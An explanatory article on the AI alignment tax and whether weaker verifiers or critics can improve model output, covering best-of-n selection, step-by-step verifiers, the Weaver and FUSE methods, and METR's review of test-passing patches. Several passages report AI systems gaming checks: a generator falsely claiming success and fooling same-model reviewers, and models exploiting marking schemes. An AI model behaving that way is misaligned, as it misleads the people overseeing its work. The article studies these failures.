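# When weaker AI checkers improve performance instead of taxing it

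## The alignment tax and the claim that checking can reverse it

The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) gives up by using a safer method. Alignment means that an AI system does what its developers and users intend, including in situations they never tested. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a wiki page on a forum about AI and reasoning, counts developer time, extra computing and lost performance as part of the tax. The earliest use listed in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry comes from a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

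The same page describes a scale from "No Tax" to "Max Tax". At "No Tax", the aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At "Max Tax", aligning the system destroys all of its performance. A negative tax would lie beyond the "No Tax" end. The safer method would also perform better, so a company that cared only about its product would choose it.

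Checking might reverse the alignment tax. If a second AI system reviews the first system's work and catches enough mistakes, the finished work improves, and customers will pay for better work whatever they think about AI safety. Surprisingly, the second system could be the weaker of the two.

### What the tax measures

Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety team, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the expense of the alignment work itself, including researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release. Leike took his figures from InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions.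 He guessed that developing it had cost roughly 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 cost. The first run through the process took about nine months, and by the time he wrote, his team could do it in three by reusing code and data.

The performance tax is a model's score before the safety step minus its score after. If a model scores 70 on a test before safety training and 65 afterwards, the tax is 5 points. If it scores 73 afterwards, the tax is minus 3 points, meaning safety training made the model better at that test.

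Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this subtraction in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, and their results for a single model include both positive and negative taxes. They put Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, through two rounds of safety training. Its score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, rose from 56.59 to 99.87. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, its score fell from 67.28 to 43.25, a tax of 24 points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it rose from 22.90 to 26.94, a tax of minus 4. The negative figure deserves little weight, because GPQA questions offer four choices and both scores are close to the 25 expected from blind guessing. Still, the spread shows that a tax is specific to a capability and a baseline, so a claim that a method has a negative tax is incomplete unless it names both.

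Some researchers define the alignment tax so that it cannot be negative. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, count only losses, so their formula returns zero whenever a model reasons better after safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. That approach is better because experiments should determine whether the tax is ever negative. The comparison also needs a fixed level of safety, as in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026). Otherwise a developer could report a tiny tax for a method that barely makes the model safer.

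Leike also proposed converting lost performance into money by asking how much more computing the aligned model needs, each time it runs, to get back to the old score. One way to use that extra computing is best-of-n, which draws n answers from the model and returns the one that an automatic scorer rates highest. Always running best-of-2 doubles the computing, so Leike calls it a 100 percent tax. (He puts best-of-4 on a tenth of all tasks at 40 percent, but by his own definition it should be 30, since only three of the four draws are extra.) The conversion applies to checking because best-of-n is a form of checking. A checker can push the performance tax below zero and still require more computing, so the buyer has to weigh the gain in performance against the price of that computing.

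### Checkers, and what "weak" can mean

The generator is the model or agent that produces the work, and a checker is any system that judges it. A verifier is a checker that returns a score or a pass/fail verdict, while a critic describes in words what is wrong. When the work is a change to a computer program, a critic is usually called a reviewer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes a similar difference in the feedback used for training. A mark for the final answer alone doesn't show the model which step failed, while feedback on each step is more like a teacher pointing to line 3 and saying that the logic broke down there.

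People who argue for checking that uses little compute often call the checker "weak", but the term is too broad. It can mean that the checker is less capable than the generator at the task. Shepherd, a critic model from Meta, has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), few compared with leading systems. *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025), an essay from AE Studio, a company with an alignment research programme, cites Shepherd as evidence that a small critic can improve a larger model's output.

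"Weak" can also mean that the checker's verdicts are often wrong, which can happen even when the checker is as capable as the generator. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes using separate instances of the same AI as reviewers. The reviews usually gave a reasonable picture of straightforward work. On harder work, the reviewer sometimes believed false claims of success in the generator's write-ups, occasionally even when it had been instructed to look for that exact kind of cheating. These observations mostly involved Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the rate of such failures may have changed.

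People confuse weakness in a checker with two other properties, difference and slowness. A checker is different from the generator if it makes different mistakes. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* (2026), a later essay by Leike, gave the example of human science, where separate groups work independently, make different mistakes and correct one another. This can work even when the groups are equally skilled. The commenter worried that research done by one model, or by a few closely related ones, would lose this correction. A checker can also be slow without being weak. A set of software tests that takes an hour to run may almost never give a wrong result, but programmers who change their code every few minutes will still be tempted to skip it.

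Arguments for checking often switch between these meanings. Suppose a small model from one company finds bugs that a large model from another company left in its own code. Finding bugs may take less ability than writing correct code, or the small model may have different blind spots, in which case a large model from the small model's company might have found even more. Both explanations are reasons for using the checker, but only the first supports the idea that a less capable checker is good enough. An experiment that changes the checker's size and source at the same time can't distinguish between the two explanations.

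### The 2024 case for a negative tax

AE Studio's researchers made the general argument in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, posted on LessWrong in September 2024, a few months before the essay that cites Shepherd. The post begins with a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65 percent of whom disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. The survey is evidence of little beyond opinion in the field.

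AE Studio's main example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is more convincing. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. AE Studio says the leading companies adopted this alignment technique because it improved their products, probably not out of concern about catastrophe. The post also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper reporting that alignment training improved the company's large models but made those below about 10 billion parameters perform worse. Other support came from rewarding a model for each step of its reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) had already claimed that this method has a negative alignment tax in mathematics.

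AE Studio claimed that some techniques move the whole trade-off curve, so that a developer gets more performance and more safety than an unaligned system would offer. The developer may still have to choose between a little more of one and a little more of the other. The best case would be a technique that removed the risk of catastrophe and improved capability so clearly that every company trying to build advanced AI had to adopt it to stay competitive.

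The most useful objection in the comments was that a whole technique can't have a negative tax, because small changes in how people use it alter the result. The commenter's example was their own proposal, *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, in which separate instances of a language model review what an AI agent plans to do. The reviewers can check whether an action will work and what it will cost, which makes the agent better at its job. They can also check whether the action is ethical, which adds a little time to every run and is therefore a small positive tax. The commenter made a similar argument about RLHF. If a company told its raters to reward answers for being helpful and not for being harmless, its model would probably become more useful still. On this view, the lowest possible tax is zero, and the apparent gains should be credited to capability work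 that uses the same technique.

In its reply, AE Studio conceded that classing entire techniques might be too simple, and divided them into two groups. Some techniques can serve either alignment or capabilities, depending on how a developer sets them up. AE Studio put the commenter's review method in this group and agreed that these techniques have no inherent negative tax. Other techniques improve both at once because of how they work. AE Studio called RLHF the best example of these, since it accounts for much of the difference between the raw GPT-4 and the released version, and that difference goes far beyond refusing bad requests.

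The two sides used different baselines. AE Studio compared a model that has had RLHF with one that has not, while the commenter compared RLHF that rewards harmlessness with RLHF that leaves it out. The tax could be negative in the first comparison and positive in the second. For checking, the concession matters more than the disagreement, because the technique that AE Studio conceded was a checker. "Checking has a negative alignment tax" is therefore too broad to be true or false. Researchers can instead test a particular checker, looking for particular faults, against whatever the buyer would otherwise have used.

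Other commenters raised objections that apply to any version of the argument. One pointed out that if a company knows a cheaper way to improve its model, money spent on alignment is still a tax, even if the alignment work also improves the model. AE Studio answered that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way. Another commenter noted that alignment research could make AI more useful on average while leaving safe advanced AI harder to build than dangerous advanced AI, and AE Studio agreed. A third claimed that RLHF makes matters worse by hiding failures.

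### The argument in five premises

Applied to checking, and with these objections in view, the argument needs five premises.

1. *A checker weaker than the generator can find or repair enough errors to raise quality.* "Weaker" here means less capable. The hope rests on the fact that judging is often easier than producing: someone who could never have written a proof may still notice a step that doesn't follow. How much easier depends on the task, and for some conceptual work it may hardly be easier at all.

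2. *The gain survives the checker's own mistakes.* A checker can approve work that is wrong (a false pass) or flag work that is sound (a false alarm). Take 100 answers, 90 of them sound. A checker that catches half of the bad answers and wrongly flags a tenth of the sound ones raises 14 flags, and 9 of those are false alarms. If the generator then "repairs" sound answers, quality can fall. Better generators make this harder, because they leave fewer errors to find and more sound work to damage.

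3. *Checkers that differ from the generator and from each other add more than one checker used repeatedly.* The case for variety depends on this premise. If five passes by one model find as many faults as one pass each by five different models, companies have a reason to buy checking and no reason to buy varied checking.

4. *Buyers value the gain above its cost and above what the same money buys elsewhere.* The second half of this premise answers the commenter who asked about cheaper improvements. A company could spend the money on a stronger generator, or on letting the existing one work for longer.

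5. *The checks they buy also catch alignment failures.* A customer who pays for a reviewer wants to find bugs. Alignment needs someone to find, for example, an AI agent that reports success on work it never did. These can be the same fault, but they need not be. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, note that alignment work matters both commercially and for safety, and they advise governments to support specifically the work that reduces accidents or misuse. That advice would have little point if commercial demand reliably produced such work.

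If the first four premises hold, varied checking pays for itself. The fifth premise is needed to show that it also improves safety. Without it, companies would buy the checks and profit from them, but alignment failures would continue as before.

The conclusion would matter because of competition. Leike argued that customers will leave a company whose alignment work has damaged a capability they care about if a rival offers a similar model without the damage. Customers who use a model through an API can switch easily, and he thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less than either, though he warned that the products also differed in other ways. The pressure may be even stronger between countries. *Strategic Preemption Under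 Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race between the United States and China in which it is rational for each side to keep the tax as small as it can.

If the tax is positive, developers need a reason to accept it. The EA Forum's entry on the subject attributes to Christiano the idea of persuading developers individually or helping them coordinate. Persuasion relies on goodwill, and coordination usually needs an enforceable rule. A lower tax reduces the need for both, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to add and does little harm to general capabilities. A safeguard with a negative tax would need neither goodwill nor a rule, since a company that dropped it would be selling a worse product. AE Studio compares this to solar and wind power, which spread in many places once they became cheaper than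 fossil fuels. But a company that checks its AI's work for profit will stop when the next check costs more than it earns, even if faults remain.

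## Choosing the best of many answers with a verifier

Best-of-n is the clearest test of the first premise because the verifier can only choose among answers the generator has already written, so any improvement has to come from that choice.

### From one answer to many

A language model picks each word partly at random, so its answer to the same question varies between tries. To use best-of-n on a school maths problem, a developer has the generator write, say, 100 solutions. The verifier reads the problem with each solution and scores the solution, usually by estimating the probability that it is right. A program then returns the solution with the highest score. Neither model needs further training.

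The method can't return a right answer that the generator never wrote. Researchers measure this limit with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is right. If the generator has the same chance p of solving every question, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, because the generator fails a question only when all k answers are wrong. A generator that is right 30 percent of the time would have a pass@10 of 97 percent.

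Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes pass@k lower than it would be if they were all equally hard. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The model solved the average problem 27 percent of the time. If the problems had been equally hard, its pass@10 would have been 96 percent. It was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

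A perfect verifier would find a right answer whenever there was one, so its accuracy would equal pass@k. The shortfall of a real selection method is the generation-verification gap, the share of questions for which a correct answer was among those drawn but was not selected. The gap can be enormous. With enough samples, the same Llama model wrote at least one right answer to 98 percent of the MATH problems. Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and needs no verifier, stayed near 43 percent. (On multiple-choice tests, pass@k exaggerates what the generator knows. A hundred blind guesses among four options will almost certainly include the right one.)

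Choosing can be easier than producing because some answers are hard to find but quick to confirm. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but multiplying 83 by 97 to confirm the answer takes a few seconds. Language models also write from beginning to end, so an early mistake usually spoils everything after it, while a verifier can look at the finished solution. A badly calibrated verifier can still be useful. If it scores all 100 solutions too generously but ranks a correct one highest, the user gets a correct answer. Choosing stops being easier when the only way to check an answer is to work it out again, as with the sum of a long column of figures.

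### What a pass is worth

A simpler version of the method shows how much an unreliable verifier can add. The generator writes one answer at a time, the verifier passes or rejects it, and the process stops at the first pass. Let p be the generator's accuracy, t the chance that a right answer passes, and f the chance that a wrong one does (a false pass). On any one draw, the answer is right and passes with probability pt. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. Rejected answers drop out, so the accuracy of the final answer is the share of passes that are right:

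accuracy = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the generator is right 30 percent of the time, and the verifier passes 80 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 24 of the 30 right ones pass, along with 14 of the 70 wrong ones. Of the 38 that pass, 63 percent are right, up from 30 percent without the verifier. Since 38 percent of answers pass, the generator has to produce about 2.6 answers per question to get one that does.

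The same result is easier to see in odds. The generator's answers are right at odds of 3 to 7. A pass multiplies those odds by t/f, which is 4 here, giving 12 to 7. The verifier therefore helps whenever it passes right answers more often than wrong ones. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the verifier could have solved the question itself, which is why a less capable checker could be enough. (More draws can't push accuracy above this level, so false passes set a ceiling.)

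If the developer allows only a few draws, sometimes no answer passes. Iyengar accounts for this by multiplying the formula by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where N is the number of draws and s is the chance that a draw passes. In the example, one draw gives 24 percent, which is worse than using no verifier, because the verifier rejects some right answers and Iyengar counts an empty result as a failure. Three draws give 48 percent, and ten give almost the full 63 percent. Best-of-n differs slightly because it returns the top-scoring answer instead of any answer that passes. Iyengar shows that with many draws, its accuracy depends on how often the very highest-scoring answers are right.

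The formula holds for individual questions, and applying it to average accuracy can give a badly wrong result. Suppose the generator solves half of the questions 60 percent of the time and never solves the other half. Its average accuracy is still 30 percent. The same verifier raises accuracy on the first half to 86 percent but can't improve the second half, so overall accuracy is 43 percent, not the 63 percent the formula gives for the average.

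An experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows the same shortfall. A model with about a billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 512 school maths problems, and a single answer was right 20.9 percent of the time. Choosing with a perfect grader raised accuracy to 77.2 percent, which equals pass@32. When 10 percent of the grader's verdicts were reversed at random, accuracy was 53.1 percent, compared with the roughly 70 percent the formula would predict if all the problems were equally hard. That was still better than majority voting, at 45.5 percent. With 30 percent reversed, accuracy was 28.7 percent, worse than majority voting. Random reversals may also be less harmful than real errors, since a persuasive wrong answer can fool a real verifier every time.

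### A small model with a verifier against a much larger one

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI produced the best-known early result in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They collected 8,500 school maths problems, each taking two to eight steps, and called the collection GSM8K. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them, but the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, failed on many. Extrapolating from their results, the researchers estimated that a model trained simply to write solutions would need 10^16 parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80 percent.

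They tried a verifier instead. They first trained a generator on the problems for only two passes through the data, because longer training made its solutions too similar to one another. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict those labels. On test problems, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one.

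A 6-billion-parameter model paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model answering alone, a gain that Cobbe and colleagues described as about equal to making the model 30 times larger. The verifier didn't help when there were few training problems, probably because it memorised correct answers before it learned what good reasoning looks like.

The comparison gave the small models more computing when answering. If computing is proportional to model size, writing and scoring 100 solutions with the small pair takes about seven times as much as writing one solution with the large model. The result also doesn't show a weak checker improving a stronger generator, because the verifier was the same size as the generator and, in most experiments, started as a copy of it.

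Cobbe and colleagues provided better evidence in a second experiment, which varied the generator's and verifier's sizes separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and verification remained very effective even when the verifier was far smaller than the generator. The researchers suspected that the small verifier was relying on rough signs of a good solution rather than checking it thoroughly. That would explain why a small model was enough and why it eventually failed. Accuracy improved as the generator wrote up to 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall because the larger pool included wrong solutions that fooled the verifier.

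### Marking every step

Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged a flaw in labelling solutions by their final answers. A solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and the verifier then learns to approve it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the 2023 paper that claimed a negative alignment tax, an OpenAI team that included Cobbe and Leike compared a verifier trained on final answers with one trained on a human judgement of every step.

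The team hired people to read solutions written by a model based on GPT-4 and label each step as positive, neutral or negative. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To avoid wasting the labellers' time on obvious mistakes, the team mostly showed them solutions that the current verifier rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since each of these had to contain a mistake the verifier had missed. In a smaller experiment, the team estimated that choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

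The step verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the solution, so one bad step can give a solution that otherwise looks good a low score. A ten-step solution with 95 percent on every step scores 0.60. If one of those steps drops to 10 percent, the score falls to 0.06.

The team tested both verifiers on 500 MATH problems held out of training, with up to 1,860 solutions per problem to choose from. The step verifier chose a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the problems. The final-answer verifier did only slightly better than majority voting, and the step verifier's lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

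This comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two verifiers had learned from different solutions. The team therefore ran a second comparison with small models, whose initial training had used about 200 times less computing. The large step verifier replaced the human labellers, so the team could train both kinds of small verifier on the same solutions. Step-by-step marking gave better results at every size of training set.

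Performance also held up on recent American school exams and mathematics competitions, which were too new to have been in the models' initial training data. Over 234 questions, the step verifier chose correct answers 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the final-answer verifier and 61.3 percent for majority voting. But the final-answer verifier did worse than majority voting in calculus (68.9 percent against 80.0 percent), chemistry and physics. A developer who installs a verifier without testing it on the kind of work it will judge could end up with worse answers than before.

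The paper bases its claim of a negative alignment tax on a comparison of the two ways of training a verifier. The team considered step-by-step marking safer because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, while rewarding outcomes alone might teach a model to get the right result by exploiting the marking scheme. Step-by-step marking was also more accurate, so they concluded that its alignment tax was negative and hoped this would encourage others to adopt it.

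The experiments support only the part of that claim about accuracy. The team also argued that safety would be greater, but didn't test this. They didn't train the generator with either verifier, and the danger they described would arise during such training. Both verifiers in the main experiment came from GPT-4, as did the generator, so the results don't show what a less capable checker can do.

The OpenAI team warned that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics. Even within mathematics, it conflicted with a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues, which found that both kinds of supervision led to similar accuracy on school-level problems. The OpenAI team thought the results differed because the two studies used different amounts of supervision. Their own results suggested that a little step-by-step marking does about as well as a lot of final-answer marking, and that step-by-step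 marking does better when there is more of it.

A later theoretical result, *Verify to Amplify* (2026), helps explain why checking steps could be so powerful. A generator that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will complete a ten-step solution without a mistake only about 11 percent of the time. If a perfect verifier checks each step as it appears and makes the generator redo the bad ones, every solution comes out right, and the generator writes 12.5 steps on average instead of 10. The paper proves a more general version for verifiers that have to learn from examples. The verifier only needs to judge whether the newest step is correct, given that the earlier ones are. The proof assumes that it can learn to do this with a limited number of mistakes, which may not be true for tasks less orderly than mathematics.

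### Weaver: many unreliable verifiers in place of one good one

The OpenAI teams trained verifiers specifically for mathematics. Most developers don't have the labelled data to do that, but they can download dozens of general-purpose models that judge answers with varying accuracy. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 of these into a system called Weaver. The figures below come from the August 2026 version.

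The 33 verifiers have between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Some are reward models, which developers train to score answers in a way that reflects human preferences. The others are chat models prompted to decide whether an answer is correct. Averaging the scores of ten highly ranked reward models gave 69.1 percent accuracy, barely more than the 68.4 percent from taking the generator's first answer. Individual verifiers differed in accuracy by as much as 37.5 percentage points, and an average gives the poor ones as much influence as the good ones.

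A weighted average would be better, but finding the weights usually means comparing each verifier's verdicts with known answers, which takes a lot of labelled data. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried the usual methods with labels for only 1 percent of the data, accuracy fell by 20.1 percent on average.

Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose three verifiers, A, B and C, make independent mistakes, and each is as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones. Let a be twice A's accuracy minus one, so that a is 0 for coin-flipping and 1 for perfect accuracy, and define b and c the same way. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in a fraction (1 + ab)/2 of cases.

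Suppose A and B agree 74 percent of the time, A and C 66 percent, and B and C 62 percent. Then ab = 0.48, ac = 0.32 and bc = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.64, so a = 0.8 and A is right 90 percent of the time. The same steps give 80 percent for B and 70 percent for C, without using any known correct answers.

Weaver does this for all pairs of verifiers at once, with separate rates for right and wrong answers. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn the 33 verdicts on an answer into a probability that it is right, and returns the answer with the highest probability. In the example, a = −0.8 fits equally well, which would mean that all three verifiers are wrong most of the time. Methods of this kind rule that out by assuming that most of the verifiers are better than chance.

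The more troublesome assumption is conditional independence, which means that once you know whether an answer is right, knowing one verifier's verdict doesn't help you predict another's. Models that share a blind spot break this assumption by approving the same wrong answers. Suppose shared mistakes raise the agreement between A and B from 74 to 80 percent, while the other two rates stay the same. The calculation now puts A's accuracy at 95 percent and C's at 68, so A gains influence at C's expense because it shares B's mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reduced the problem by converting scores to yes-or-no verdicts and dropping verifiers that passed nearly everything or nearly nothing, which made the remaining verdicts less correlated.

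Weaver still needs some labels. It uses known answers for about 1 percent of the test questions, or five to ten questions per benchmark, to estimate how often the generator is right and to set the passing score. In one comparison in the paper's appendix, average accuracy was 79.0 percent with a fixed passing score, 84.5 with 1 percent of the labels and 87.5 with 5 percent. In another comparison there, accuracy was already 87.5 with 1 percent, so it's unclear how much going from 1 to 5 percent helps. The researchers also used labels from the benchmarks' training questions to find and leave out reward models that did no better than chance.

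In the main test, Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question. The questions came from MATH, the science test GPQA and two MMLU sets covering a range of academic subjects. The table also includes OpenAI's commercial reasoning model o3-mini, which gave one answer per question.

| Accuracy (%) | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
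| First answer | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| Pass@100 | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |
| o3-mini, one answer | 94.4 | 74.0 | 92.2 | 86.0 | 86.7 |

Weaver reduced the generation-verification gap to 4.2 points, from 19.7 with majority voting. In the abstract, Saad-Falcon and colleagues compare the improvement with the difference between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (69.0 percent) and o3-mini (86.7 percent). Their introduction gives 73.9 and 88.2 percent for the same models, but the abstract's figures are the ones to use because they match the paper's main results.

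"Weak" in the paper's title means unreliable, not necessarily less capable than the generator. Some of the verifiers are as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The researchers also tested QwQ-32B, which is smaller but specialises in step-by-step reasoning and may well be better than Llama at these questions. Weaver's success may therefore come partly from verifiers that could already answer the questions correctly.

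A second test comes closer to the first premise because no verifier was larger than the generator, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The first answer was right 47.2 percent of the time, majority voting reached 57.2 percent and Weaver reached 70.0 percent. Weaver's score nearly matched majority voting with the 70-billion-parameter model. But pass@100 was 97.4 percent, 27 points above Weaver, though lucky guesses on the multiple-choice questions account for some of that gap.

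Running 33 models on 100 answers to every question takes a lot of computing, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained one verifier with only 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score. According to the abstract, it keeps 98.7 percent of Weaver's accuracy (a later section gives 98.2 percent) and cuts the computing for verification by up to 99.97 percent.

This is a striking result for a model less than a hundredth the size of the generator, but the verifier learned from Weaver's scores on 80 percent of a benchmark's questions before judging answers to the remaining 20 percent. When the researchers trained it on only 5 percent of GPQA, accuracy was 42.6 percent, about the same as taking the first answer. A company could use such a verifier for a steady stream of similar questions, but the larger models would first have to check answers to many of them.

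### Follow-up work in 2026

*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for any labels. Lee, Ma and colleagues doubted that language-model verifiers make independent mistakes, and Weaver's published data confirmed their doubts. An older statistical method that assumes full conditional independence did worse than a plain average in 7 of the 10 settings they tried.

FUSE needs a milder condition, independence within groups of three verifiers, and adjusts the verdicts to fit it better. If the condition holds, certain ratios calculated from the verdicts should all be equal. FUSE measures how far they are from equal, without knowing any correct answers, and changes each verifier's pass mark to bring them closer together. It then estimates how reliable each verifier is on the particular question and chooses weights accordingly, since a model that judges algebra well may judge geometry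 badly.

FUSE uses no labels, but it typically matched or beat methods that use some, including Weaver. Lee and colleagues also tested it on harder material, such as problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where it had no clear advantage over a plain average. On that material, the plain average was already close to the best possible combination of their verifiers. Several of the tests reused Weaver's data, so they confirm that weighting works on those answers and verdicts but don't replicate the result on new data.

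Another group has applied Weaver's weighting outside question answering. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) compares it with majority voting and the best single verifier for judging computer-generated layouts, where there is no final answer to look up. According to the paper, Weaver needs enough diversity among its verifiers, so near-copies of one good model would not be enough.

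A verifier that beats majority voting may be choosing well among the answers, or it may be better at the task itself. In the second case, the developer could skip the generator and ask the verifier to answer the question. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates these possibilities on questions about videos, using five verifiers and a fixed set of candidate answers. The weakest verifier gained the most from seeing the candidates, as one would expect if choosing takes less ability than answering. But whether a verifier beat the majority vote depended first on how much room the vote left for improvement, and second on the verifier's strength. On the TempCompass benchmark, a verifier from a different model than the generator beat the vote by 7.94 points. The weak verifiers also tended to choose answers by their position in the list instead of by what happened in the video, which an average score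 would not reveal.

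## How weak a checker can be before the gain disappears

False passes limit the accuracy that extra draws can reach, and on hard questions that limit can be very low. Suppose the generator solves a question 2 percent of the time and the verifier, as in the earlier example, passes 80 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 16 of the 20 right ones pass, along with 196 of the 980 wrong ones. Fewer than 8 percent of the passing answers are right, and drawing more answers doesn't change that share.

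The verifier would have to pass right answers at 49 times the rate it passes wrong ones for half of the answers it passes on this question to be right. If it still passed 80 percent of right answers, it could pass only 1.6 percent of wrong ones. But the same verifier raised accuracy from 30 to 63 percent on an easier question, so whether a checker is too weak depends on the question as well as the checker.

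### Why extra draws can make things worse

Most developers have a mixture of easy and hard questions. Suppose the generator is right 60 percent of the time on half of them and 2 percent of the time on the rest, with the same verifier as before. Most of the easy questions get a passing answer within a draw or two, so later draws go increasingly to the hard ones. As a result, 64 percent of the answers that pass on the first draw are right, compared with only 24 percent of those that pass on the fifth.

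Whether these late passes are worth having depends on how harmful a mistake is. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, another draw is worthwhile only when more than c/(1 + c) of the answers that pass on that draw are right. When the harm and the good are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. The developer in the example should then stop after two draws, because only 43 percent of the answers that pass on the third are right. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80 percent, and the developer shouldn't use this generator and verifier at all.

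In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same pattern in real programs. They used two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare its output with the correct one. Extended versions of both collections add many more tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the truth, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones was a false pass. They drew at least 200 programs from each model for each HumanEval task, and 50 for each MBPP task.

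Programs from weaker models were more likely to be false passes, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. This limited what the weaker models could achieve. Some could not have matched a single answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o even with unlimited draws, because GPT-4o's first answer was right more often than their passed answers were.

Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for false passes. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of draws was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though the calculation ignored the cost of computing. With larger penalties, the best number could be zero.

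Poor tests caused much of the problem, so better tests would allow larger gains. One task asked for a program that returns only the positive numbers in a list. An incorrect program passed even though it also turned decimals into whole numbers, because the original tests contained only whole numbers. The experiment also favored the verifier because people had written the tests, which never rejected a correct program. Tests written by a language model could be worse at both catching incorrect programs and accepting correct ones.

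### Fixes that pass the tests but that maintainers would reject

In a study published in March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, looked for false passes in working software. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. For each problem, an AI agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and an automated grader runs tests to decide whether it solves the problem. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches to three projects. The patches came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

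Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of these, and METR treated that figure as the best score an AI could reasonably get. Even after METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their score from the automated grader.

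The number of rejected patches that count as false passes depends on what the buyer wants. Some patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, so they are false passes by any standard. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Those flaws matter to a company that has to maintain the code for years, but may not matter to a buyer who only needs to run a script once.

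METR warned against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a patch after review. METR also thought that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so more recent ones may do better. But having an agent retry until its patch passes would probably add more false passes, since the tasks that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones.

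### Over-optimisation

A verifier that scores answers instead of only passing or rejecting them creates a further danger, because a developer who keeps looking for higher scores will eventually find answers that the verifier overrates. Over-optimisation means selecting or training so hard on a checker's score that true quality stops rising or starts to fall. This happened with OpenAI's verifier for school maths problems, where accuracy began to drop after 400 solutions per problem.

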